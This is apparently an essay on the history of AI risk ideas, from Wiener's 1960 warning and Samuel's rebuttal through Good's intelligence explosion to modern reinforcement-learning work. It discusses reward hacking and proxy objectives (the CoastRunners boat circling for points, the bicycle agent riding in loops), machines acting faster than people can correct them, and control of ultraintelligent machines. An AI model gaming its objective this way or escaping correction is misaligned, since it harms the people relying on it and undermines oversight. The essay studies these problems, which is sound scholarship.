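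Wiener had taken the genie from the *Arabian Nights*. He had also written that automatic programming can leave designers without an effective understanding of a machine's "real tactical intentions", which is probably why Samuel put "intentions" in quotation marks.

Wiener had already rejected the second step at the start of his article, where he attributed it to "the man in the street". Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, then made the same claim.

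Samuel and Wiener meant different things by "put in". A short program can find the millionth prime number, 15,485,863. The programmer in a sense put that answer there, because it follows from his instructions, but he may not have known it. Samuel was right that a program's behavior follows from its instructions and data, and Wiener was right that its author may not foresee that behavior. Samuel's checkers program used the learning rule he gave it to arrive at weights he had not chosen.

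### What the reply leaves standing

Samuel's strongest reply was to Wiener's claim that full intelligence and full subservience don't go together (W4). Wiener had not explained how a machine would acquire wishes of its own, so Samuel could fairly answer that a machine has no will.

But a machine without a will can still be dangerous if it acts too fast for its operator to control (W2). Wiener's example was a driver who sees an obstacle but can't stop the car before it hits a wall.

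Samuel's reply is even weaker against the claim that a machine given the wrong purpose will achieve it (W3). In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output. Running through the night and using up all the glass are subsidiary intentions in Samuel's sense, since they follow from the owner's instruction by rules that somebody wrote. The owner still goes bankrupt, although no part of the factory has malfunctioned or developed a will. Samuel's third step is a good description of how this happens. He wrote that the machine has the programmer's intentions "as specified in advance", and Wiener was worried about the difference between what people specify and what they want.

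Samuel could have said that the fault in such a case lies with the programmer. It does, but Wiener was warning programmers.

The choice Samuel offered at the end, between magic and denying the human will, would not have troubled everyone in his field. Burck (1964) reported in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, considered people no more and no less determinate than computers. In their view, a person's genes supply the first program and experience does the rest of the programming. Wiener would probably have agreed, since cybernetics explained deliberate movement in people and machines in the same way.

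So Samuel and Wiener disagreed about whether machines could have a will, and about how much it matters that a program follows its instructions. But they hardly disagreed about whether a machine could be given the wrong purpose. Samuel had pointed out in 1959 that his program would learn to lose its pieces if someone reversed one sign.

### Who took up the warning?

Wiener's warning had been well known outside computing for years. In the early 1950s, Time's *Come the Revolution* described him as a prophet whom hardheaded businessmen listened to. When he spoke as guest of honor at a management society's dinner in Manhattan, the magazine already referred to his "standard warning" that automatic factories might arrive too quickly. Freethink reproduces a newspaper clipping headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil". Hong reports that *God and Golem, Inc.* was widely read and reviewed, and quotes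 a comic poem from 1961 in which scientists fear that thinking machines will "make mincemeat of Wieners".

Social critics had similar fears. The historian Lewis Mumford argued in 1964 that large technical systems were escaping human control, even by the managers who supposedly ran them. This overlaps with Wiener's point about speed, but Mumford's remedy was to put human personality back into technology, which an engineer could not do much with. The problem of stating a purpose correctly was closer to engineering, but it attracted less attention.

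David Johnson, an electrical engineer, and Arthur Kobler, a psychologist, both at the University of Washington, published the most careful follow-up in *Science* in November 1962. History of Information's *The Man-Computer Relationship* reprints their opening and conclusions, which start from Wiener's article and quote its sentence about a machine that wins a war game on points but loses the country. They wanted to set out the precautions that would prove Wiener's prediction false. They thought this was urgent, partly because the head of an association of machine accountants had said that computers would soon make 80 to 90 percent of executive decisions in American industry.

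Johnson and Kobler mostly blamed people. They wrote that a computer's output has "an aura of respectability", which tempts a person who is unsure of his own judgment to accept a partial answer because it is neat. One of their examples, which Burck describes, involves a proxy objective. A computer plots the route of a new highway from physical factors alone, without accounting for how ugly the result will be.

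They advised keeping human judgment between machines' decisions and the people affected, at least until people could say more exactly what they wanted from the machines. That is sensible for a highway, which takes years to build. It helps less in the case that worried Wiener most, where the machine acts before anyone can review its decision. Johnson and Kobler knew about this problem but had no solution. According to Burck, they worried that military computers would leave the people nominally in charge no time to decide.

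### "Supposition and extrapolation"

Burck complained that these warnings made a one-sided case, drawn "not from experience, but from supposition and extrapolation". He was writing about Johnson and Kobler, but the complaint applies equally to Wiener, whose examples were also imaginary. Burck also said that the warnings made a valid point and would give pause to anyone but a fool, so quoting only the complaint makes *Fortune* sound more hostile than it was.

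He gave several reasons for not worrying too much. Military and computer experts were already studying the problem of speed. Programming forces people to state their problems more thoroughly than ever before, so they would almost certainly notice the shortcomings of their programs. A company that handed its judgment to a machine would lose business to smarter competitors. He also took the warnings themselves as evidence that people would heed them.

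The argument about competition is the best of these. If one bottle factory bankrupts its owner, other owners will learn from it. But it depends on mistakes being small enough to learn from, which is not true of a nuclear war. The argument that people heed warnings because someone has issued them is much weaker. Governments took thirteen years to agree on controls after Molina and Rowland's warning about the ozone layer, and that warning had much better evidence.

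Burck also came close to conceding Wiener's point about purposes. He wrote that if a problem involves human motives, someone will have to tell the computer exactly what those motives are and what to do about them. He added, "That will not be easy." He had been talking to Ulric Neisser, a psychologist who had written about pattern recognition with the AI researcher Oliver Selfridge. Neisser said that a computer is single-minded about the problem assigned to it, while a person always has several motives at once. This difference does not matter in technical work, where success is simple to define, but he thought it would become extremely important if people used computers for military, economic or moral decisions. Neisser, who knew the research well, was making the same point as W3.

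### What AI researchers were arguing about

Several leading AI researchers in these years expected more from machines than Wiener did, and most did not say that he overestimated machines. In the 1960 article, Wiener passed on his friends' guess that a machine would play master chess in 10 to 25 years. He declined to make his own prediction, and added that the brain would stay ahead at some level of reasoning for a long time. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and Burck found him sticking to that prediction with three years left. Marvin Minsky of MIT was optimistic about a coming era that "will quite possibly be dominated by intelligent problem-solving machines".

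Most of the critics these researchers felt they had to answer thought that machines could never be intelligent. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation surveyed attitudes toward intelligent machines around 1960 and dealt mainly with objections of this kind. The best-known critic was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, who compared AI to alchemy.

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a draft MIT memo, Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus at length of incompetence. Dreyfus had quoted, as an example of boasting, Wiener's statement that chess machines could match the textbook moves of a master game up to some point in the middle. Papert defended Wiener by pointing out that Dreyfus had left out the next sentence, in which Wiener said that when the machines go wrong they "will go very wrong and commit absurdities". Papert then added that the incident was unimportant, since Wiener was "not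 a leader in programmed Artificial Intelligence".

Papert made that remark about chess, though it can be mistaken for a rejection of Wiener's warning. Elsewhere in the memo he sympathized with people who feared what technology would do to society, and mentioned the "grave social and psychological problems" that advanced robots would bring. He thought these problems had no bearing on his subject, which was whether anyone could build the robots.

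This may explain much of the silence about Wiener's warning, which both sides could ignore without rejecting it. Someone who is busy proving that machines can be intelligent has little reason to discuss what happens if a machine has the wrong purpose, and a critic who thinks intelligent machines are impossible has even less.

### Samuel's later views

Samuel kept returning to the subject. The abstract of *Artificial Intelligence: A Frontier of Automation* (Samuel, 1962) begins with the claim that AI is "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He was writing in a social science journal, and one threat he had in mind was unemployment, which he expected AI to reduce.

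Two years later he gave Burck a fuller account. He expected programs to modify their own rules, then the way they modified them, and even to instruct one machine to design and build a more powerful one. But he thought no machine would do this until people had shown it how, and that showing it would require them to understand more, so they would necessarily stay in charge.

Samuel now allowed for one apparent exception, that people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain and that it might act independently of them. In 1960 he had described belief in magic as one of only two ways to accept such an idea. By 1964 he thought it was possible but very unlikely, and he compared the odds to the chance that every American would have a heart attack on the same night.

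Burck supported this with an estimate that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But Burck gives the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, so the cells would cost $500 million and the connections $10 billion. The published figure is nearly 100 million times the correct total of $10.5 billion. Nobody could have built a brain for $10.5 billion in 1964 either because, as Samuel said, nobody knew how to connect the parts. But readers of *Fortune* would have thought the project far more absurd than Burck's assumptions implied.

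By 1981 Samuel was harsher about Wiener himself. Samuel praised a 1952 paper by Wiener as level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article. He wrote that Wiener had in later years developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He called it one of the ironies of fate that Wiener had died too soon to see how much good computers would do.

Samuel's comments don't support his conclusion very well. He says Wiener was complacent in 1952 partly because Wiener thought computers would always be severely limited compared with the brain. He then explains how wrong this was, since engineers could now expect to fit a million circuit elements on a chip one centimeter square. But if Wiener was calm because computers were weak, he had less reason to be calm once they became powerful. Wiener seems to have concluded this himself by 1960.

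In the passage Samuel quotes from the 1952 paper, Wiener also says that the danger of machines is that they embody "our own stupidities and shortcomings". This idea is similar to the bottle factory example. Samuel seems not to have objected to it when Wiener presented it as a reason for confidence.

He was right that there had been no disaster, and twenty years without one is some evidence against Wiener. It is probably weak evidence, because by 1981 few people had given a learning machine anything important to do.

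### Who used Good's chapter?

Nobody seems to have written a reply to Good comparable to Samuel's reply to Wiener. The closest thing is Samuel's interview with Burck, which came out a few months before Good's chapter. It shows that an intelligent person could accept part of Good's argument and reject the rest. Samuel thought that machines would design more powerful machines (G2), but he denied that people would be left behind (G3), because he believed that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes "a higher order of intelligence" than the machine will have.

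This principle is hard to reconcile with Samuel's own career, since he taught a program to play better checkers than he could. He understood better than the program how to learn checkers, but that is a different skill from playing it. The principle is also hard to reconcile with his prediction. If a teacher must be more intelligent than the pupil, no machine could design a machine more intelligent than itself. Samuel may only have meant that the second machine would be faster or larger, in which case he and Good agreed on less than they seem to have.

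The best-known early uses of Good's ideas were outside research. Good advised the director Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Arthur C. Clarke's 1968 novel of the same name credits "Minsky and Good" with discovering, in the 1980s, how to grow neural networks automatically. This detail draws on Good's interest in artificial brains but does not mention an intelligence explosion. In 1993, nearly thirty years after Good published the famous paragraph, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted it in an essay predicting that machines would soon surpass people. Most people who use the paragraph now do so for the same purpose.

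Citation totals don't measure how much researchers used the argument in between. A total counted today mixes papers from the 1960s with papers from the 2020s, when far more people were writing about AI, and most of the citations may well be recent. Most of the chapter is also about the brain, so a psychologist might have cited it in 1970 for its theory of cell assemblies without caring about machines that design machines. Judging whether the chapter was influential or forgotten requires a count of the early papers that cited it for the explosion argument.

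From what is known, researchers neglected Good's argument more than they resisted it. Resistance would have left traces, such as hostile reviews or rebuttals, and the argument seems to have provoked few of either. Good also gave his readers little to oppose, since he recommended building the machine and mentioned the problem of control in half a sentence.

### Does Barber's list fit?

Some of the response to Wiener was resistance in Barber's sense, but less than the image of him as an ignored prophet suggests. Samuel opposed Wiener openly and gave his reasons. The best evidence of resistance is that some scientists didn't engage with the warning at all.

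Steve Heims, a physicist and historian, spent several years asking mathematicians and scientists what they thought of Wiener's social concerns. Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (2017) quotes his account of the typical answer, which was that Wiener was a great mathematician but an eccentric, and that when he talked about society, a subject outside his expertise, they "just couldn't take him seriously". This is what Barber meant by resistance from specialization, because they objected to the speaker and could have dismissed anything he said about society for the same reason. But Heims was summarizing many conversations, and he had asked about Wiener's social views in general, which included the refusal to work for the government or industry that Wiener had announced in 1947. A mathematician who was put off by that refusal might have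 had no opinion about learning machines.

Professional standing fits Wiener's case poorly. In Barber's cases the victims were usually obscure, like Waterston, or seemed to be, like Rayleigh when his name was missing from a paper. Wiener was one of the most famous scientists in America. U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* introduced him as one of the world's foremost computer experts. Papert's remark shows that AI researchers ranked him lower than the magazines did, and they had some reason to, because Wiener did not write programs.

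There was also rivalry between schools. Papert made fun of the "romantic kind of cyberneticist" who expects intelligence to emerge from a machine with random connections. John McCarthy later recalled that he had chosen the name "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics, because he did not want to accept Wiener as a guru or have to argue with him. But McCarthy chose the name in 1955, so it could not have been a response to Wiener's 1960 article. The rivalry made AI researchers less likely to read Wiener sympathetically, but it did not give them any particular objection to what he said.

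Existing beliefs account for more of Samuel's position. He said in 1960 that machines only carry out instructions, and he repeated it in 1964, in one place almost word for word. Barber would count a conviction like that as a cultural source of resistance. The belief was also true, though incomplete, and Samuel had better grounds for it than almost anyone else at the time. He was wrong to think that it answered Wiener, but people make that kind of mistake in ordinary arguments, and it needs no sociological explanation.

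Burck's complaint about supposition fits Barber's heading of views about method. It was also reasonable, because no machine had yet ruined anyone by pursuing the wrong purpose. Asking for evidence is resistance only if the person would still reject the claim after seeing it, and in 1964 nobody had any evidence to show Burck.

Religion seems to have turned some people against the research rather than the warnings. According to Burck, many researchers disliked the phrase "artificial intelligence" because it upset people who thought it sacrilegious to imitate the brain, and some of those people may have welcomed the warnings. Age doesn't explain the researchers' response either. Samuel was 58 when he wrote his reply to Wiener, who was 65. Minsky, one of the most optimistic researchers, was still in his thirties.

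Scientific organizations did not exclude Wiener. He first gave the article as a lecture at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, to its committee on promoting human welfare, and the association's journal then printed it, Samuel's reply, and Johnson and Kobler's follow-up. Money is a more plausible source of resistance. IBM sold computers, and Hong describes how the military paid for much of the AI research in that period, including the Navy's support for the Perceptron, an early neural network. Wiener's main example was a machine that loses a war, and he had publicly refused to do military work, so an AI researcher with a military grant had an obvious reason to find him inconvenient. None of the people quoted here objected on those grounds, but they would have been unlikely to do so in print.

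Neisser and Johnson made the same claim as Wiener. Neisser, who knew AI research firsthand, told *Fortune* that single-minded machines would be dangerous in military and moral decisions. Johnson was an electrical engineer. Neither man had Wiener's reputation for eccentricity or his quarrel with the government, and Burck treated both with respect. Yet their warnings don't seem to have changed what anyone built either. If researchers had been rejecting Wiener mainly because of who he was, these warnings should have had more influence.

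## Could the warnings have been connected to what was known in the 1960s?

Stent's theory could explain why Neisser and Johnson had no more effect than Wiener. If researchers couldn't connect the warning to what they already accepted, it made no difference who delivered it. Checking this requires examining each claim separately, because a control engineer in 1960 and an AI researcher in 1965 accepted different things.

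### What researchers accepted by about 1965

Control engineers had analyzed delays since the 1930s and knew that a sensible correction can do harm if it comes late. Suppose a man wants his shower at 40 °C and the water is at 30 °C. At each step he adjusts the temperature by the difference between what he feels and what he wants. If he feels changes at once, he adds 10 degrees and the water stays at 40 °C. If he always feels changes one step late, the temperature goes 30, 40, 50, 50, 40, 30, 30, 40, and keeps swinging for as long as he follows the rule.

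Wiener applied the same reasoning to people in charge of machines, because "human action is a feedback action". He added that trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

Specialists in optimization had standard methods for finding the best plan under stated limits. One was dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s for decisions that follow one another. It gives every situation a value:

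V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + V(s′) ]

Here s is the present situation, a is an action, r(s, a) is the immediate reward, and s′ is the situation that follows. The best action has the largest total of immediate reward and later value. Whoever sets up the problem supplies r, and the method gives no weight to anything r leaves out.

Among people who wrote game-playing programs, Samuel was quite open about using a substitute for the real goal, though he did not use the term "proxy objective" for it. A program that could look far enough ahead would need only one test, "Is the machine still in the game?" His program could not look that far ahead, so it used the weighted score instead.

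In the theory of computation, Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that a single machine can imitate any other if it is given a description of that machine. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts later studied networks of simplified neurons. In his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann explained that, by their result, such a network can carry out any behavior that can be described completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. So theorists had some reason to think that machines could match brains, and no proof that they couldn't.

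### The chains for Wiener's claims

The claim that learning machines act in ways their makers did not foresee (W1) needs almost no chain of reasoning to connect it to what was known in the 1960s. By 1960, AI researchers had a program that had found weights its author never chose and used them to beat him.

Checking the claim that machines act faster than people can correct them (W2) takes one multiplication. A machine that takes 1,000 actions a second will complete 2,000 before a person who needs two seconds can stop it. If the person first spends ten minutes working out what the machine is doing, it will complete 600,000 actions in that time.

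A skeptic could have answered that no learning machine of the time acted nearly that fast. Samuel's program took about thirty seconds a turn, so anyone could have switched it off between moves. The skeptic could also have said that 2,000 actions do no harm if people can undo them. Both replies are fair, but they question whether the conditions hold, which doesn't affect the arithmetic. Wiener thought that non-learning automata were probably already used in the systems for push-button war. Fast machines and learning machines both existed, and he was forecasting that someone would combine them.

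The chain for the claim about wrong purposes (W3) is a little longer. Suppose programmers give a machine a war game in which the score counts enemy targets destroyed and omits the country's own losses. The machine compares two plans:

- Plan A destroys 9 targets and loses 8 cities.
- Plan B destroys 5 targets and loses none.

The machine picks plan A, because 9 is more than 5. Every step was within the reach of a programmer in 1960.

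The repair was too. If each lost city costs w points, plan A scores 9 − 8w and plan B still scores 5, so the machine chooses plan B whenever w is more than one half. But the programmers first have to think of the cities, and then decide how many targets a city is worth, which is not a programming question.

The same example shows why a more capable machine makes the problem worse. A weak planner that never came across plan A would choose plan B, and its programmers might conclude that the score was fine, but a stronger planner using the same score would find plan A and choose it.

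Samuel had reported a real case of a faulty score ten months before Wiener's article appeared. In checkers, two kings can beat one from almost any position. If a program has stored all these positions as wins, every move it considers leads to a winning position, so the score doesn't favor the move that finishes the game, and the program can keep moving indefinitely without winning. Samuel fixed this by lowering the score slightly for each move needed to reach the win, so that a near win counted for more than a far one. He wrote that several early attempts at learning had failed because the programmers had not dealt with this problem properly.

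The designers wanted the game to end, but the score left that out. The example was mild, since the program only delayed the ending and nobody lost anything. Still, an engineer who complained that Wiener's cases were all imaginary could have found a real one in the *IBM Journal*.

The claim that full intelligence and full subservience do not go together (W4) was hard to connect to what was known, because nobody in 1960 could say how a machine would come to want anything. The closest thing to a mechanism is a remark in von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), a book based partly on lectures he gave in 1949. He argued that a very complicated machine could survive its own errors only if its parts had a good deal of autonomy, so that some could take over when others failed. Such parts might also turn against one another and stop being "friendly and cooperative". This is a reason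 to expect conflict inside the machine, but it would take several more steps to show that the machine would defy its owner. The book also came out six years after Wiener's article.

### What researchers did not have

Samuel's stated reasons for studying a game help explain why the problem of wrong purposes looked so small. He wanted an activity with a definite goal and at least one intermediate measure known to point toward it. The rules had to be definite and known, which he said was not true of many economically important problems. People also had to know enough about the activity already to judge the machine's progress.

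These were sensible conditions for research, but they ruled out nearly every case where W3 would matter much. Checkers has rules that define winning, but no such rules exist for running a factory or fighting a war, where people care about many things that nobody has written down. No learning program of the early 1960s could act in such a setting, so none could do serious damage there.

Researchers also had no general account of machine objectives. They could fix one score at a time, as Samuel did with his kings, but they could not say how far a proxy can depart from what people want before maximizing it becomes harmful, or how a machine might work out people's purposes for itself. Dynamic programming did not help because it requires someone to specify the reward first.

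Von Neumann also came close to the difficulty. His point about networks covered any behavior that people can describe completely, but he doubted that a complete description would always fit in a practical amount of space. His example was visual analogy, the ability to see that two figures are alike. People can recognize a triangle even if its sides are curved, its outline has gaps, or only shading shows its shape. A full description of such likenesses might take thousands or millions of volumes, and the simplest one might be a wiring diagram of the visual part of the brain.

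He did not extend this to human wishes, but readers in the 1960s could have done that too, because his lecture had been in print since 1951. If nobody can write down what makes two shapes look alike, programmers should not expect to write down everything a country wants from a war. This argument gives a reason to expect trouble but no way of dealing with it.

Measuring the failure was also a problem. To show that a machine is pursuing the wrong purpose, researchers need both the score it maximizes and a separate measure of what people wanted. Samuel had both numbers for checkers, because he could count games won and had also calculated how well the program's preferred moves agreed with the masters' moves in published games. For a war machine, the separate measure would be the outcome of a real war.

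Samuel could still have run a modest experiment by training his program on a score that counted only the pieces it captured, ignoring those it lost, and recording whether it won fewer games as that score rose. Nobody seems to have tried this. The result might not have impressed anyone, since a checkers player would have predicted it, but it would have tested Wiener's claim quantitatively with only a few nights of machine time.

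### Building a machine and designing one

The claim that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines (G2) goes against a common intuition, which is that a machine can make only things simpler than itself. A machine tool, for instance, is more complicated than the bolts it turns out. Von Neumann thought this was probably true of simple machines, but he showed how a more complicated one could escape it. He imagined machines floating among a large supply of loose parts, and combined three of them:

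1. A constructor builds any machine whose description it receives.
2. A copier duplicates the description.
3. A controller has the constructor build the new machine, has the copier duplicate the description, and puts the copy into the new machine.

If somebody gives this combination a description of itself, it builds a duplicate that includes the description, and the duplicate can do the same. With a different description, it can build something larger and more complicated than itself.

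Mathematicians could read in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958), by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that von Neumann had identified a critical size for machines. Machines below it can build only smaller machines, while some at or above it can reproduce or even evolve. Nothing in the theory of computation therefore prevented a machine from making a more complicated one.

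However, von Neumann pointed out that a more complicated product needs longer instructions, and someone has to supply them. In his construction, people write the instructions, but Good's machine would have to write them as well as follow them.

One of the two ideas about how instructions might improve without a human designer was evolution. A random change in the description produces a different machine, which may occasionally be better, although von Neumann expected most changes to be fatal. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* argues that in 1949 he was really looking for the minimum complexity needed for evolution, since he considered self-replication trivial (even crystals replicate). But evolution on Earth has been slow, so it is poor support for an intelligence explosion.

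The other idea was to have a machine search for programs. In January 1958 The Harvard Crimson reported on R. M. Friedberg's experiments at IBM, in which a simulated computer named Herman worked with a "teacher" and a "learner". Friedberg wanted a machine that could do things "without being told precisely how". A follow-up paper, *A Learning Machine* (Friedberg, Dunham and North, 1959), compared runs with and without a mechanism that graded individual instructions, and found that grading could help. It also treated the automatic correction of faulty programs as a kind of search. This was probably the closest anyone came in the 1950s to a machine that improves programs, but it was still very far from a machine that could design a better computer.

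The intelligence explosion (G3) needs a scale for measuring improvement as well as a method. Good gave no figures for the size or speed of the improvements, and nobody could have estimated them without such a scale. In his 1949 lectures, von Neumann defined a machine's "complication" as its "potentiality to do things", and admitted that the idea was vague. He also said it is meaningless to call a machine good or bad, fast or slow, without specifying the kind of problem. A machine that is excellent at mathematical analysis may be hopeless at translation. Good's argument required each machine to be better than the last at designing machines, and nobody had a way to measure that.

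Von Neumann suggested that engineers might be close to the limit of what they could build without fundamental new insights. He added that such statements can sound "awfully ridiculous 5 years later", and this one now looks wrong.

The ultraintelligent machine itself (G1) faced fewer objections in principle, although nobody had a description of what to build. One objection was that a machine with as many parts as a brain would break down constantly. Von Neumann had answered this by replacing each wire with a bundle of wires and taking the value that nearly all of them carried as the signal. In Shannon's summary, components that fail once in 200 operations can be combined into one that fails once in 10²⁰, but this takes 60,000 times as many parts. A machine as large and fast as the brain could then run for a hundred years with about one error.

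### Did Good's brain theory get in the way?

Good acknowledged that his subassembly theory of the brain was speculative. He said a proper quantitative version would be hard to formulate and the experiments would be laborious and expensive. He offered "no blueprint", and he expected none until "many people have talked big, and others have built small". He presented his conclusions as mainly his own opinions, which he thought was unavoidable in any paper on the subject at that date.

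G2 and G3 do not depend on the theory, so it did not make them any harder to connect to what was known. Good had described the explosion in 1959 in a few sentences that do not mention the brain.

Relying on the subassembly theory weakened Good's forecast. The theory was his main suggestion for getting from the computers of 1965 to the first ultraintelligent machine, which he expected to contain a huge artificial neural network. Samuel had written in 1959 that such networks were a long way from being practical, because the ones people could build were so much smaller than an animal's. A reader who agreed with Samuel would have thought Good's approach was unworkable for the time being, and might not have gone on to ask what would happen if it succeeded.

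So much neuroscience may also have put some readers off Good's chapter, but Stent's test doesn't cover problems of presentation. Any difference in reception between the chapter and the 1959 lecture would prove little, because a lecture and a published chapter reach different people.

### Premature, or only doubtful?

All of this was arguably premature. A researcher who accepted every word of Wiener's article in 1960 would not have known what to do next. There was no machine in an open setting to study, no theory of objectives to extend and, outside games, hardly anything to measure. Stent similarly said that geneticists could not do much with Avery's discovery or build on it. His definition of prematurity also refers to a discovery's implications, and it was unclear what Wiener's warning implied for someone trying to write a better chess program.

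The opposing argument starts from the difficulty Avery's readers had in seeing how a uniform molecule could carry information. Nobody in 1960 seems to have had this kind of difficulty with W3, least of all Samuel, who had written about give-away checkers. People doubted that anyone would put such a machine in charge of something important, but that was doubt about a forecast, not a sign that the reasoning was missing a step.

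For Wiener's first three claims, the second case is stronger. Stent used the missing connection to explain why geneticists did little with Avery's result. If a claim were premature just because it was hard to use, his explanation would again be a tautology. Johnson and Kobler also drew at least one implication of Wiener's claims in 1962, when they called for human review of machines' decisions.

Wiener described the war game in words, and the version above adds only numbers, so the chain of reasoning for W3 is not a later reconstruction made simpler by hindsight. The gap in Good's argument was also visible at the time. Samuel told *Fortune* in 1964 that no machine would design a more powerful one until people had shown it how, and nobody could show it.

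| Claim | Field and date | Missing step | Verdict | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1: learning machines surprise their makers | AI, 1960 | None | Not premature | Signs that programmers could predict what their programs would learn |
| W2: machines outrun correction | Control engineering, 1960 | None | Not premature | An engineer's objection to the reasoning about delay, and not just to the forecast |
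| W3: a machine achieves the wrong purpose it is given | AI, 1960 | None in the basic argument; no general theory or measure | Not premature, but hard to use | Papers or letters in which informed readers tried to follow the argument and could not |
| W4: full intelligence excludes full subservience | AI, 1960 | How a machine would acquire aims of its own | Premature, except on the modest reading | A mechanism that researchers accepted at the time |
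| G2: an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones | Theory of computation, 1965 | None in the logic; no method of machine design | Not premature as an "if" statement | A proof, accepted at the time, that machines cannot improve on their own design |
| G3: an intelligence explosion follows | AI, 1965 | How large each improvement would be, and how long it would take | Premature | An estimate from the time, based on real programs |
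| G4: the machine can tell people how to control it | AI, 1965 | How to make it docile in the first place | Premature | A worked-out method of control from before 1965 |

"Premature" in the table does not mean "true". A researcher who set G3 and G4 aside in 1965 was following Polanyi's advice reasonably well.

The verdict on W3 is the least secure. It depends on separating the basic argument from the general theory, and someone who thinks Wiener's real claim was about machines of any kind, in any setting, could fairly say that one war game doesn't establish it. On that broader reading, AI researchers in 1960 lacked a reason to believe that a result from one case held in general, and Glass thought geneticists were in the same position in 1946.

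## What connected Wiener's warning about wrong purposes to machine learning?

Over the sixty years after Wiener's article, AI researchers developed both the theory of objectives and the measurements that his argument about wrong purposes had lacked. Much of the early work came from people who only wanted to get a robot or program to learn.

### The purpose becomes a separate part

During the 1980s and 1990s researchers developed trial-and-error learning into a general method called reinforcement learning. After each action the machine gets a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behavior to collect as much reward as it can over time:

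total reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count slightly less. The same procedure can learn backgammon or control a robot arm, and designers switch between tasks mainly by changing the reward. In Samuel's checkers program, the purpose lay partly in the fixed piece count and partly in the rule that compared earlier scores with later ones. In reinforcement learning, the purpose is a single formula that somebody has to choose and that other people can read and disagree with.

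Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (1998), includes a warning very close to Wiener's. If designers reward a chess program for taking pieces, it may find a way to take them even if that loses the game. Sutton and Barto advised rewarding it only for winning.

That advice works in chess because the rules define winning. But a robot that gets a reward only for finishing a long task may never finish it by luck, and then it learns nothing, so designers add smaller rewards along the way. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm did this with a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but did not penalize it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start.

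Suppose, ignoring γ, that each meter toward the goal earns 1 point, moving away loses none, and the goal is 100 meters away. Riding straight there earns 100 points. A loop that goes 5 meters closer and 5 meters back earns 5 points a lap, so after 21 laps the program is back where it started with 105 points, more than it would have earned by riding to the goal.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which extra rewards are safe. If the extra reward for a move equals the change in a score assigned to each situation, then moving away subtracts exactly what moving closer added, so each lap of the loop adds nothing. They proved that extra rewards of this form never change which behavior is best. The proof assumes that the designer already has the right basic reward and only wants to speed up learning.

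Ng and Russell dropped that assumption in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They tried to infer a reward by watching someone who was already good at the task, instead of writing one down. They found that behavior alone never identifies a single reward, since a reward of zero for everything makes all actions equally good and so fits any behavior. So they added a preference for rewards under which the expert's choices beat the alternatives by a wide margin. Their method also assumed that the expert acts well, so a machine that watched a poor checkers player might conclude that the player was trying to lose.

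Wiener had told people to be sure of the purpose they put into a machine. After 2000 that advice had a technical version, with data, algorithms and a known source of error.

### Research problems, and a boat

In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues restated the danger as a list of research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They distinguished two ways an objective can go wrong. Designers may leave out something that matters, which leads to negative side effects, as when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because its objective doesn't include avoiding damage. In reward hacking, the machine finds a loophole. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess could close its eyes. None of the problems on the list required an especially intelligent machine, so a graduate student could start work on them with the programs of the day.

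At the end of that year OpenAI published a clear example. Its researchers had trained an agent on a boat-racing game, *CoastRunners*, which awards points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress toward the finish. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there and hit them repeatedly, while catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. It never finished the race, yet on average it scored about 20 percent more than human players.

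Burck had complained in 1964 that the warnings rested on supposition instead of experience. The boat example provided some experience, though nobody had lost anything by it. It also included both measures needed to test Wiener's claim, since anyone could compare the score with whether the boat finished.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that more careful design, such as rewarding finishing, would not fully solve the problem. They compare a reward to a contract. Economists and lawyers have known for decades that contracts leave gaps, because people make mistakes, can't enforce some terms and can't afford to write down every case. A human employee fills the gaps with common knowledge of what the community considers wrong, which a machine that has only the reward lacks.

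### What happens when an objective leaves something out?

These examples were still single cases, and a skeptic could have asked whether the pattern held in general. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general answer. Like Wiener, it begins with a folk tale, that of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.

In their model, people care about several features of the world and prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one feature means less of another. The designer gives the machine an objective that includes only some of the features, and the machine keeps changing the world to score higher on that objective.

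A simple example has two features, x and y. The true value to people is √x + √y, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. Resources limit x + y to 10. The machine maximizes only √x.

| x | y | Machine's objective, √x | True value, √x + √y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

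At the start x is scarce, and a little more of it is worth three times as much to people as a little more y, so the machine's wrong objective helps them at first. After (5, 5), the y it takes away is worth more to them than the x it adds. At (9, 1) they are only as well off as they were at the start, and at (10, 0) they are worse off than if they had never switched the machine on. Someone who watched only the machine's objective would have seen it improve steadily throughout.

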